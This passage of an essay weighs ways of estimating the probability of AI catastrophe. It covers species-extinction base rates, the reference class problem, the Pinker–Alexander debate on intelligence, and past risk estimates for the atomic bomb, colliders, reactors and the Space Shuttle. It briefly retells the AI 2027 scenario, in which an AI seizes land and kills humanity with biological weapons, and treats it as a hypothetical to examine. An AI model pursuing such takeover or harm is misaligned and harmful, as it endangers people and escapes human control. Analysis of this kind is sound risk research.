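Nobody keeps statistics on loss of control, so the last column uses a rough test. It counts a species as having lost control if it is extinct or if people could now confine or destroy all of it. Gorillas and cattle clearly meet the test. Many species in the first two rows may not; rats, for example, are hard to eliminate even from a single city. For the great apes, changing the definition of doom moves the base rate from 0% to 100% on the same data. The test fits animals only loosely, though. Gorillas never governed anything or planned their future, so it is odd to say they lost control of it in the way people might.

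The classes are also arbitrary. Biologists count humans as great apes, so the extinct human species could go in the same row as the gorillas. That row would then have eleven species, four of them extinct, and a single extinction rate of 36% would replace the separate rates of 0% and 100%.

The rows also cover different lengths of time. If the losses of very large mammals had come at a steady rate over 50,000 years, each species would have had about a 0.33% chance of dying out per century. The same calculation for all mammals since 1500 gives about 0.27%, so most of the gap between 81% and 1.4% comes from the length of the period. But the ancient losses were actually concentrated on certain continents, often in the few thousand years after skilled hunters arrived. Australia lost nearly nine in ten of its genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals, while Africa lost about one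 in five. A common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and had time to become wary of them. If so, the danger from a more intelligent rival may depend as much on how suddenly it arrives as on its intelligence.

### Hájek's problem

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek explains why more counting won't tell us which row to use. He discusses a difficulty that the logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century. Venn imagined that Madeira's climate harms nine out of ten Englishmen who live there but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, but for John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, one gives a 90% chance that Madeira will harm him and the other a 90% chance that it will help him.

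Philosophers usually treated this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects people who define probability as a degree of belief, or credence. They can simply report how confident they are that Smith will recover. But if the only rule is that a person's credences must be consistent with one another, Smith's doctor can be as confident as he likes, and nobody can say why Smith should listen to him. To make credences a useful guide, believers in subjective probability usually add a rule that ties them to evidence, for example that a credence should match the known frequency. They then face the original problem of deciding which frequency to use.

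Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of recovery given that he is an Englishman and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no unconditional chance. This removes the contradiction between the two statistics, though Hájek admits that it doesn't tell Smith which of them to act on. Similarly, the 81% describes very large mammals and the 0.5% describes species on the Red List. Neither is the probability of anything happening to humanity without an argument that we resemble the members of that class.

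Cosmos Institute concludes that there is "no principled way to choose" between the possible descriptions of an AI catastrophe. That goes a bit too far, because the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If Smith's doctor had records of Englishmen with tuberculosis in Madeira, he should use those and ignore the rest. The principle also gives us a reason to compare humans with large mammals rather than land snails. But the narrowest relevant class for AI would be species that built something more intelligent than themselves, which has no known members, and every class that does have members leaves out something that could decide the outcome.

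It is reasonable to group humans with the species least likely to die out, because more than eight billion of us live across every continent, while most of the birds that have become extinct since 1500 lived only on islands. But the passenger pigeon is a reason not to rely on this argument for a low base rate. Billions lived in North America in the early nineteenth century, and commercial hunters and loggers wiped them out in the wild within a few decades. The last one died in a zoo in 1914.

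### Averaging the classes

Averaging the classes, as one might when nobody knows which is right, gives a result that depends on how many rows the table happens to contain. The six extinction rates in the table average 30%. Birds, amphibians and reptiles each have an extinction rate since 1500 of between about 0.3% and 1.5%. Adding them as three new rows would lower the average to about 21%, even though anyone reading the first version already knew that broad groups of animals have low rates.

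Weighting the rows by relevance is better in principle. Suppose a person uses only two classes, one with a rate of 1% and the other with a rate of 100%. Giving the second class a weight of 10% produces an estimate of 10.9%, and giving it 30% produces 30.7%. Both estimates are close to the weight given to the second class, and that weight is an assumption. An insurer can find good weights by checking which groups of past drivers best predicted later claims. There have been no AI catastrophes or near-catastrophes that would allow a similar check of how much weight to give cases such as gorillas and mammoths.

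Averaging several imperfect measurements of one quantity works well when their errors tend to cancel out, as when ten people guess the weight of the same ox. The rows of the table are accurate measurements of different quantities, so their average is not a better measurement of any of them. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe turned out to be 30%, the match with the table would be luck. Cosmos Institute calls such a number a "Gettier probability", after cases in philosophy where someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by accident.

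People don't seem to base their p(doom) on these rates. If the IUCN announced tomorrow that another hundred mammal species were extinct, the base rate for mammals would more than double, to about 3%, but probably no one would double their p(doom) as a result. The Red List is a well-grounded record of what has happened to species, but it isn't evidence for a p(doom) that someone wouldn't revise when the list changed.

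### How AI differs from a rival species

The weights would matter less if AI were very similar to a new species competing with ours. But it differs in several ways, most of which could make the outcome better or worse.

Unlike gorillas, which had no part in making humans, AI companies decide what their systems learn from, test them, and keep the versions they like. People who think AI will be safe can point to dogs, which humans bred from wolves by selection. But dog breeders were much more intelligent than their animals, and could confine or kill any that bit them. Humans would be less intelligent than a superintelligent AI, and would have to do the selecting before it became too capable to correct. Hinton's example of a baby and its mother is a closer comparison, because evolution gave mothers a strong urge to care for their children. In 2025 he proposed that developers try to build something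 like a maternal instinct into AI, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably in a machine more intelligent than its makers.

Animals also couldn't negotiate. A mammoth could offer hunters nothing in exchange for its life, while people can communicate with AI systems and might be able to set up laws or trades that benefit both. How much this protects people depends on what each side could do without the other. Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct population even though they could probably communicate with our ancestors in some way and certainly had children with them. The interbreeding is certain because most people outside Africa today get one or two percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

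The Neanderthals also may not fit Alexander's claim that the more intelligent human species replaced the less intelligent every time. Their brains were about as large as ours, and archaeologists disagree about whether they were any less intelligent. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups and may have disappeared partly because modern humans outnumbered and absorbed them. If intelligence didn't determine the outcome, the row with the highest extinction rate in the table isn't good evidence for the gorilla problem.

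People destroyed other species mostly because they wanted meat or land. An AI wouldn't need meat, but it could still compete with us for land, because computers need electricity, and power stations, factories and solar panels take up space. This happens in one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author. In that ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans an obstacle, and kills them with biological weapons. This resembles a species losing its habitat, except that the AI kills the remaining humans deliberately. The scenario describes one possible route to extinction, but we can't infer from the record of animal extinctions how likely an AI would be to want that much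 land, or whether it would look for energy somewhere people don't live.

Being useful to people has protected some animals. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, although their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. People would also be useful to an AI for as long as it depended on them to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Such protection can end when the work can be done another way. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but tractors and trucks took over their work, and by 1960 there were about 3 million. Horses didn't become extinct, partly because people were fond of them, but they had no way to resist the decline. If permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, then humans surviving as cattle or horses have would still be one.

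### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

All of these comparisons assume that a machine can be to a human roughly what a human is to a gorilla. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejects that assumption. He and Alexander argued about AI in a 2022 email exchange that included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson writes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by the blunders of the language model GPT-3, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

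The argument became public in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI programmed to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

Alexander quotes Pinker's main objection in his answer to the open letter. Pinker says these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated "from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI", and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment. If he is right, a statement such as "AI will be to us as we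 are to gorillas" has no clear meaning, because there is no single scale on which to measure the two gaps.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument depends only on this. If later models keep improving, they will eventually pass humans. Nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just before then.

Alexander supports this with research on general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single factor called *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. He says Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found one in AI models too, with a single factor explaining about 80% of the variation in scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He suspects that one law might eventually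 connect intelligence to the number of neurons in animals and to the size and training of artificial networks, but he calls this speculative and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

Alexander also compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, can be longer than a person without being taller. Yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Alexander argues that words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague only when the things being compared are close. An AI may be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others for a while, but if it keeps improving, he expects it to overtake them even at its weakest skills.

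Alexander's argument about whether AI can become more intelligent than humans is stronger than Pinker's. Pinker doubted in 2022 and 2023 that language models would improve as much as they did, and he now admits he underestimated them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the open letter.

The gorilla problem needs more than a single factor that explains differences among AI models, because such a factor doesn't put models, people and gorillas on one scale. To infer that humans would lose control, we also need to know that greater intelligence would bring greater power in the situations that matter, such as running factories or persuading governments. Pinker's point about experiments applies here, since a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait for a slow reaction to finish. Before the essayist Richard Hanania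 discussed the subject with Pinker by email, he had argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, in an article he refers to in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*. If he is right, the step from human to superhuman intelligence might bring much less power than the step from gorilla to human did.

Neither side can measure those returns by looking at animals, because the record contains only one large jump in intelligence. Nobody knows whether the advantage grows or shrinks as intelligence increases beyond the human level.

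IT之家 reports that Pinker also objects that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. He had already argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the two go together in humans because we evolved by competing with one another, and that an engineered system need not have the same drives. The extinction record is most useful as a reply to this objection, because it shows that a more capable species can destroy a weaker one as a side effect of pursuing something else. The sailors who killed the last Steller's sea cows in the 1760s wanted food, and farmers who clear a forest usually have no wish to rule over the birds in it. A machine with no desire for power could do the same, but only if its goals required resources on a large scale, so Pinker's objection keeps some of its force.

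According to IT之家, Pinker takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that nobody properly restrains, and he wants independent oversight and human control. Pinker notes in his follow-up article that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. But someone could accept every step of Alexander's defense of general intelligence and still put that chance at 2% if they thought intelligent machines would be easy to control.

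### An analogy and a base rate

An *analogy* uses one case to suggest how another might work, while a base rate needs many cases. Birds gave nineteenth-century inventors a good analogy for aircraft because they showed that something heavier than air could fly, but the inventors could not have used them to estimate how often airliners would crash.

The gorilla problem is an analogy in the same sense. It shows that a species can lose its place in the world to a more intelligent one that bears it no malice and often doesn't even notice it. One clear case is enough to show that this is possible but not to estimate a base rate, and we effectively have only one. The table contains about 950 extinctions, but *Homo sapiens* was the newcomer in nearly all of them. We can learn a lot from these extinctions about what humans do to other species, but very little about how other highly intelligent newcomers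 would behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past catastrophes can give "qualitative insights" and object only to deriving numbers from them. They are right that animal extinctions are not evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI. They are also right that extinctions can't be used to work out how people might lose control of one, since no animal ever controlled humans. But a p(doom) also depends on what would happen after people lost control, and it would be strange to estimate that while ignoring the only known example of a species living at the mercy of a far more intelligent one.

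The comparison is therefore most useful against people who start from a probability close to zero and ask others to prove them wrong. Humanity's survival so far, which they often cite, is weak evidence, and The Free Press' *You Are No Longer the Smartest Type of Thing on Earth* uses pets to explain why. Its author's rabbit once bit his finger, and he observes that a tiger would have killed him, which is why most people keep pets weaker than themselves. Nobody has had to apply that rule to intelligence, because humans have been the most intelligent things on Earth since long before recorded history. We have never lived with a more intelligent rival, so our survival can't show that doing so would be safe.

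Few people who accept that a superintelligent AI will exist could justify a near-zero probability of human extinction, because they would have to be extremely sure about a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet. Suppose someone gives just a 1% chance that humans would then fare as badly as the very large mammals did. Their probability of extinction must be at least 1% × 81%, or about 0.8%. To get down to one in a million, they would have to put the chance of humans faring that badly at roughly one in 800,000.

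The same calculation doesn't support a high estimate. Someone who gives the resemblance a 50% chance gets an estimate of at least 40%, while someone who gives it 5% gets at least 4%, and the fate of the mammoths doesn't show which weight is right. The calculation also doesn't affect someone who gives a very low probability because they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligent AI in the period in question. Huang's 0% by 2030 could rest on that doubt, and how species treat one another isn't evidence about how fast a technology will develop.

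## The record of earlier technologies

Physicists and engineers had to estimate the chance of a technological disaster long before anyone gave a p(doom) for AI. In several cases, later measurements or accidents showed how accurate the estimates were.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about building an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb would set fire to the air. The explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that made more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, who would later lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train across the country to discuss this with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very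 low. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report a year later. Such a fire can spread only if the hot gas gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The gas loses energy through X-rays from its electrons, which escape through the transparent air. They calculated both rates and found that the loss was greater at every temperature they considered. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It shrank as the temperature rose, and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their finding that it fell to about 1.6 at the equivalent of more than 100 billion degrees. The bombs heated the air to only a few million degrees.

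The calculation still needed a figure for how readily nitrogen fuses. Teller estimated it from the size of the nucleus, and Wiescher calls this estimate crude but probably a reliable upper limit. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the real value. The results showed that the atmosphere was safe, but accounts of them differ. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than Teller had assumed, while Wiescher's own paper says only that the measurements confirmed Teller's estimate.

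The report gave no probability of catastrophe, but people came to cite one. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces it to a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could find no calculation that gave such a figure, so in 2000 he asked Bethe through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". The physicists had good reasons to believe that the atmosphere would not burn, but there was no probability among them.

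### Particle colliders

Half a century later, physicists could check a similar fear against events that had already happened. Critics of two new colliders, RHIC at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, worried that smashing particles together at close to the speed of light might destroy the Earth. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

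Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been causing collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least as much energy have struck the Earth since it formed, the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs. The equivalent figure is about a billion for the Sun and about 10<sup>31</sup> for the visible universe.

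Ellis and colleagues discuss an important difference between cosmic-ray collisions and those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits something that is standing still, so whatever the collision creates flies on at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. They answer that very dense stars, such as white dwarfs, would have stopped even fast-moving black holes, and these stars still exist. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that CERN's previous safety report had relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which no experiment has observed. The new report relied mainly on the survival of these stars, which astronomers can observe.

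Before RHIC opened, physicists also used the survival of the Moon and stars to calculate upper bounds on the risk of a catastrophe. Kent complains that people misread these bounds as estimates of the risk. If the risk were above a certain level, astronomers should have seen some damage. They haven't, so the risk is below that level, but it could be far below it or zero.

Even as bounds, the numbers were less reassuring than the physicists thought. One team calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and concluded that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, so if the risk were as high as the bound, we would expect the Earth to be destroyed once in that time. Another team wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people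 alive, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. The team withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, and said its case for safety rested on theory.

### The chance of a flawed argument

A safety report can give the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is wrong. If X is the catastrophe, then

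P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

P(X | sound), the figure in the report, is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

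One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a scientific argument contains a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The argument behind one of the RHIC bounds had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the LHC's safety experts spoke of a probability of disaster below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but nobody can be sure enough of their reasoning to justify a figure that low.

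In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4–8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. Their model had left out what one form of lithium in the fuel would do, and this lithium supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The physicists made this error even though they were experts who understood the relevant theory and the stakes were very high.

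However, the formula doesn't show that colliders were dangerous. Its result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. That chance could be low, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't usually make it deadly. If we change it in their example from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total probability of catastrophe falls from one in a million to two in a billion.

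People who are modest about their own knowledge can also give probabilities that are much too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within fifty years, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

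With AI, the formula matters most for extreme estimates. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, or at 99.99%, has to be almost certain that their argument contains no mistake. If the person who says 99.99% accepts a 10% chance that their argument is wrong, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% in that case, their estimate should fall to about 95%. The formula barely affects an estimate such as Hubinger's 10%, but it doesn't support that estimate either.

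### Asteroids

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids better than the risk from almost any technology. An asteroid about the size of a car burns up in the atmosphere roughly once a year. The one that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 meters wide, and its shock wave injured some 1,500 people. Asteroids of that size arrive every several decades, and larger ones are progressively rarer. Astronomers can combine records of these impacts with counts of craters on the Moon and of asteroids seen through telescopes. All three give information about the same population of asteroids, so the frequent small impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones happen. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for the largest impacts.

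Astronomers can then improve on the average by observing individual asteroids. They have found nearly all the asteroids more than a kilometer wide that come near the Earth's orbit, and can calculate where each will be for the next century. Someone who disagrees about the danger from one of them can check its path. People agree less about what humanity would do if one were coming. As titotal notes, we have no reliable way to estimate the chance that humanity would deflect it.

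But a large number of small events is not always enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that attacks became rarer as death tolls rose, in a regular pattern that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. titotal extended the line to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years, but he advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The death tolls in the data differed by a factor of about a thousand, and he had to extend the line by a further factor of ten million. If the line's slope were steeper by just 0.5, the estimate would be about 3,000 times smaller.

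A large asteroid does the same thing as a small one, with more energy. It is harder to extrapolate from small terrorist attacks to large ones, because a group trying to kill everyone on Earth would need different weapons and probably different motives from a group that bombs a train. Extrapolating from the small losses that AI has caused so far would have the same problem.

### Reactors

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know the probability of a severe reactor accident. It had almost no operating experience to go on, so it asked experts for their estimates, much as p(doom) surveys do today. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, their answers suggested a probability of about one in a million per reactor per year for an accident that could kill 3,400 people. The commission conceded that nobody could ever say exactly how low the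 probability was.

The next attempt, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), used a better method. It relied on *fault trees*, diagrams that start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A meltdown might require a broken pipe, a pump that doesn't start and a backup pump that is out for repair. Engineers have records of how often pipes break and pumps fail, so they can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. The study's estimate for a complete core meltdown was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

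Critics attacked the study. The NRC's own history says that the executive summary presented the low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified. An outside group reviewed the study and concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated its uncertainties. But according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, the reviewers also thought that engineers could estimate the risk from sequences of failures for which they had data. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

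The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). At the study's rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, we should expect about one. There have been five, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years, if we count Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011. If the study's rate were right and meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent, because a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. If we count accidents instead of reactors, there were three, and the chance of three or more at the same rate is about 8%.

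This comparison is a little unfair because the study covered only American designs, and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet type. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, while the study's rate implies an average of 0.25 over that period. Even at that rate, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one meltdown, so the American record alone can't show that the estimate was wrong. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) made a similar worldwide comparison soon after Fukushima and also found more meltdowns than such analyses implied.

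The study was probably too optimistic by a factor of three to five. The experts of 1957 seem to have done much worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radiation, so there have been two such accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the rate the experts suggested. The comparison is rough, since the experts had other kinds of reactors in mind and Fukushima's radiation didn't kill thousands. Even so, breaking the problem into parts with known failure rates seems to have worked better than asking experts to estimate the overall risk directly.

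The largest accidents remain the hardest to predict. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled data on 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima alone had caused nearly 60% of all the damage. They also found that costly accidents had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s. Someone with data on only the other 173 accidents could have measured that decline correctly and still expected far too little damage.

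### The Space Shuttle

After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission investigating the accident. He asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost three centuries and expected to lose only one.

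NASA went on to fly 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights. *Challenger* had already exploded when Feynman reported the estimates, so the 110 flights after it are a fairer test. NASA lost one shuttle in those flights, *Columbia*, in 2003. The chance of exactly one loss in 110 flights is about 37% at the engineers' rate and about 0.1% at the managers', a likelihood ratio of more than 300 to 1 in favor of the engineers. NASA redesigned parts of the shuttle after *Challenger*, but any improvement should have favored the managers' lower figure.

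*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses *Challenger* to defend acting on rough probabilities of an AI disaster. It argues that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, so the two cases differ only in degree. There were no such trials of the shuttle as a whole, but the engineers who warned against the launch had evidence about the part that failed. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and some of the worst damage had come on a cold day, though not as cold as the day *Challenger* launched. The engineers had seen a milder version of the accident they feared, and the managers could have examined the same seals.

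### Years without a nuclear war

We sometimes have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Suppose its probability, *p*, is the same every year and the years are independent. The chance of *n* years passing without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is greater than about 3/*n*, this chance is below 5%, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on *p*.

The Soviet Union became the second country with nuclear weapons when it tested its first bomb in August 1949. No nuclear power has used them against another in the 77 years since, so the bound is 3/77, or about 3.9% per year. This leaves most of the disagreement unresolved, because a risk of 3.9% per year would make a nuclear war within a century about 98% likely, but the same record would be unsurprising if the annual risk were one in a million.

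The years were also neither independent nor equally dangerous. The risk was surely higher in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in a typical month of the 1990s. Historians can add information by studying such crises and the false alarms that nearly led to a launch. But to turn a near miss into a probability, someone has to judge how likely it was to end in war. President Kennedy, who knew more about the Cuban crisis than almost anyone, still had to rely on judgment when he reportedly put the chance at between one in three and one in two.

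No such bound exists for superhuman AI. The people who fear it worry about systems that could overpower humanity, and there has not yet been a year with such systems, so *n* is zero and 3/*n* is undefined. The decades since people began writing AI programs don't count as trials of this hazard, just as the centuries before 1945 don't count as years of surviving nuclear weapons.

Counting earlier technologies instead of years also gives an upper bound on the risk, but the bound depends on how inventions are counted. If humanity has survived 100 major inventions, the 95% upper bound on the risk from the next one is about 3%. If it has survived 1,000, the bound is about 0.3%. Nobody knows whether to count printing and the steam engine as two inventions or as many smaller ones. The bound also applies to AI only if AI resembles a random draw from the list, which is the reference class problem again.

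### What survivors can observe

Records of survival have a further weakness when the event would have killed everyone. Historians can find out how many cities suffered a plague because people elsewhere were left to record it, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Everyone who looks back will see that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or enormous, so this observation may not help us tell the two apart. If it doesn't, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is close to 1.

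This *observer selection effect* weakened the case for RHIC's safety. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence that cosmic rays were harmless than it seemed, because people could exist only on a planet that had survived them. According to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the problem and used the age of the Earth to correct for it. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

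Philosophers disagree about how much survival can teach us. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be wise to suspect that they missed on purpose. But he was alive before they fired and had good reason to expect to die, whereas nobody was waiting to see whether the early Earth would survive. People alive today are more like the prisoner, so any who live to 2100 can reasonably count their survival as evidence against the most extreme forecasts.

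The effect matters less for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who knew about them. It also seems to matter little for natural disasters. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall started from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the real rate is almost certainly lower. It is probably below 1 in 87,000, because at that rate the chance of lasting that long would be only 10%. They found these bounds consistent with the lifespans of other mammal species and of extinct human species, whose disappearance we can observe.

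This bound covers asteroids, volcanoes and any natural danger that nobody has thought of. At the 1 in 87,000 rate, their combined risk is less than about 0.12% per century. As Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say, the bound leaves out dangers our ancestors didn't face, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years therefore comes almost entirely from dangers that the record can't bound.

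### Failed doomsday predictions

Skeptics can point to another long record: people have predicted the end of the world many times, and every prediction has failed. Thousands of Americans gathered on October 22, 1844, the date that followers of the preacher William Miller had set for the end of the world. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Someone who used such predictions as a reference class for AI would get a base rate of zero.

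But a prediction of human extinction can't appear in our records as a success, because nobody would be left to record it. The list would contain only failures even if such predictions were often right about the danger and humanity had been lucky. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, and their record is mixed. Ehrlich predicted famine on a far larger scale than occurred, but epidemiologists who warned of a new pandemic before 2020 were right, as were engineers who warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans.

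Some predicted harms also fail to occur because people act on the warnings. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the worst damage never came. That outcome should not make us trust later warnings less.

People have announced the end of the world in every age, for reasons that had little to do with the actual danger, so a new announcement is weak evidence of danger. This applies to a preacher who sets a date and, to a lesser degree, to an engineer who estimates the probability of doom. But we can't judge the engineer's argument from other people's failed predictions. Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere also proved unfounded, and physicists dismissed it because of their calculations about nitrogen, not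 because earlier predictions such as Miller's for 1844 had failed.

A narrower class would contain only fears that experts raised about their own technology. It might include the fears about atmospheric ignition, particle colliders, and the genetic engineering experiments that biologists paused in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules. None of the three destroyed humanity, but with so few cases the 95% upper bound on the rate of such disasters is 63%, which would rule out only the most extreme pessimists' estimates.

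### A mechanism or many smaller events

The best estimates of earlier risks had one of two kinds of support. Physicists could dismiss the risk of igniting the atmosphere because they understood how the air would gain and lose energy, and could show that the losses were greater even assuming that nitrogen fused very readily. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody has such a theory for AI. Teller's critics and supporters could argue about a single unknown number and then build a machine to measure it, while people who disagree about AI don't agree on what to measure.

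For asteroids, reactors and the shuttle, scientists and engineers could check their estimates of the risk by counting smaller events of the same kind, such as small impacts, failed pumps and damaged seals. AI systems also fail in small ways, and far more often than shuttles did. But while the pumps that fail during a meltdown are the same ones that fail on ordinary days, a superhuman AI might fail in ways that weaker systems can't. Until someone can show that small failures and a catastrophic one have the same causes, counting the small ones won't establish the probability of a catastrophe.

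## Models that break the risk into steps

Engineers in 1975 estimated the risk of a reactor meltdown more accurately than experts had in 1957, because they combined the failure rates of pipes and pumps instead of guessing the overall risk. Several researchers have tried to break down the risk from AI in the same way.

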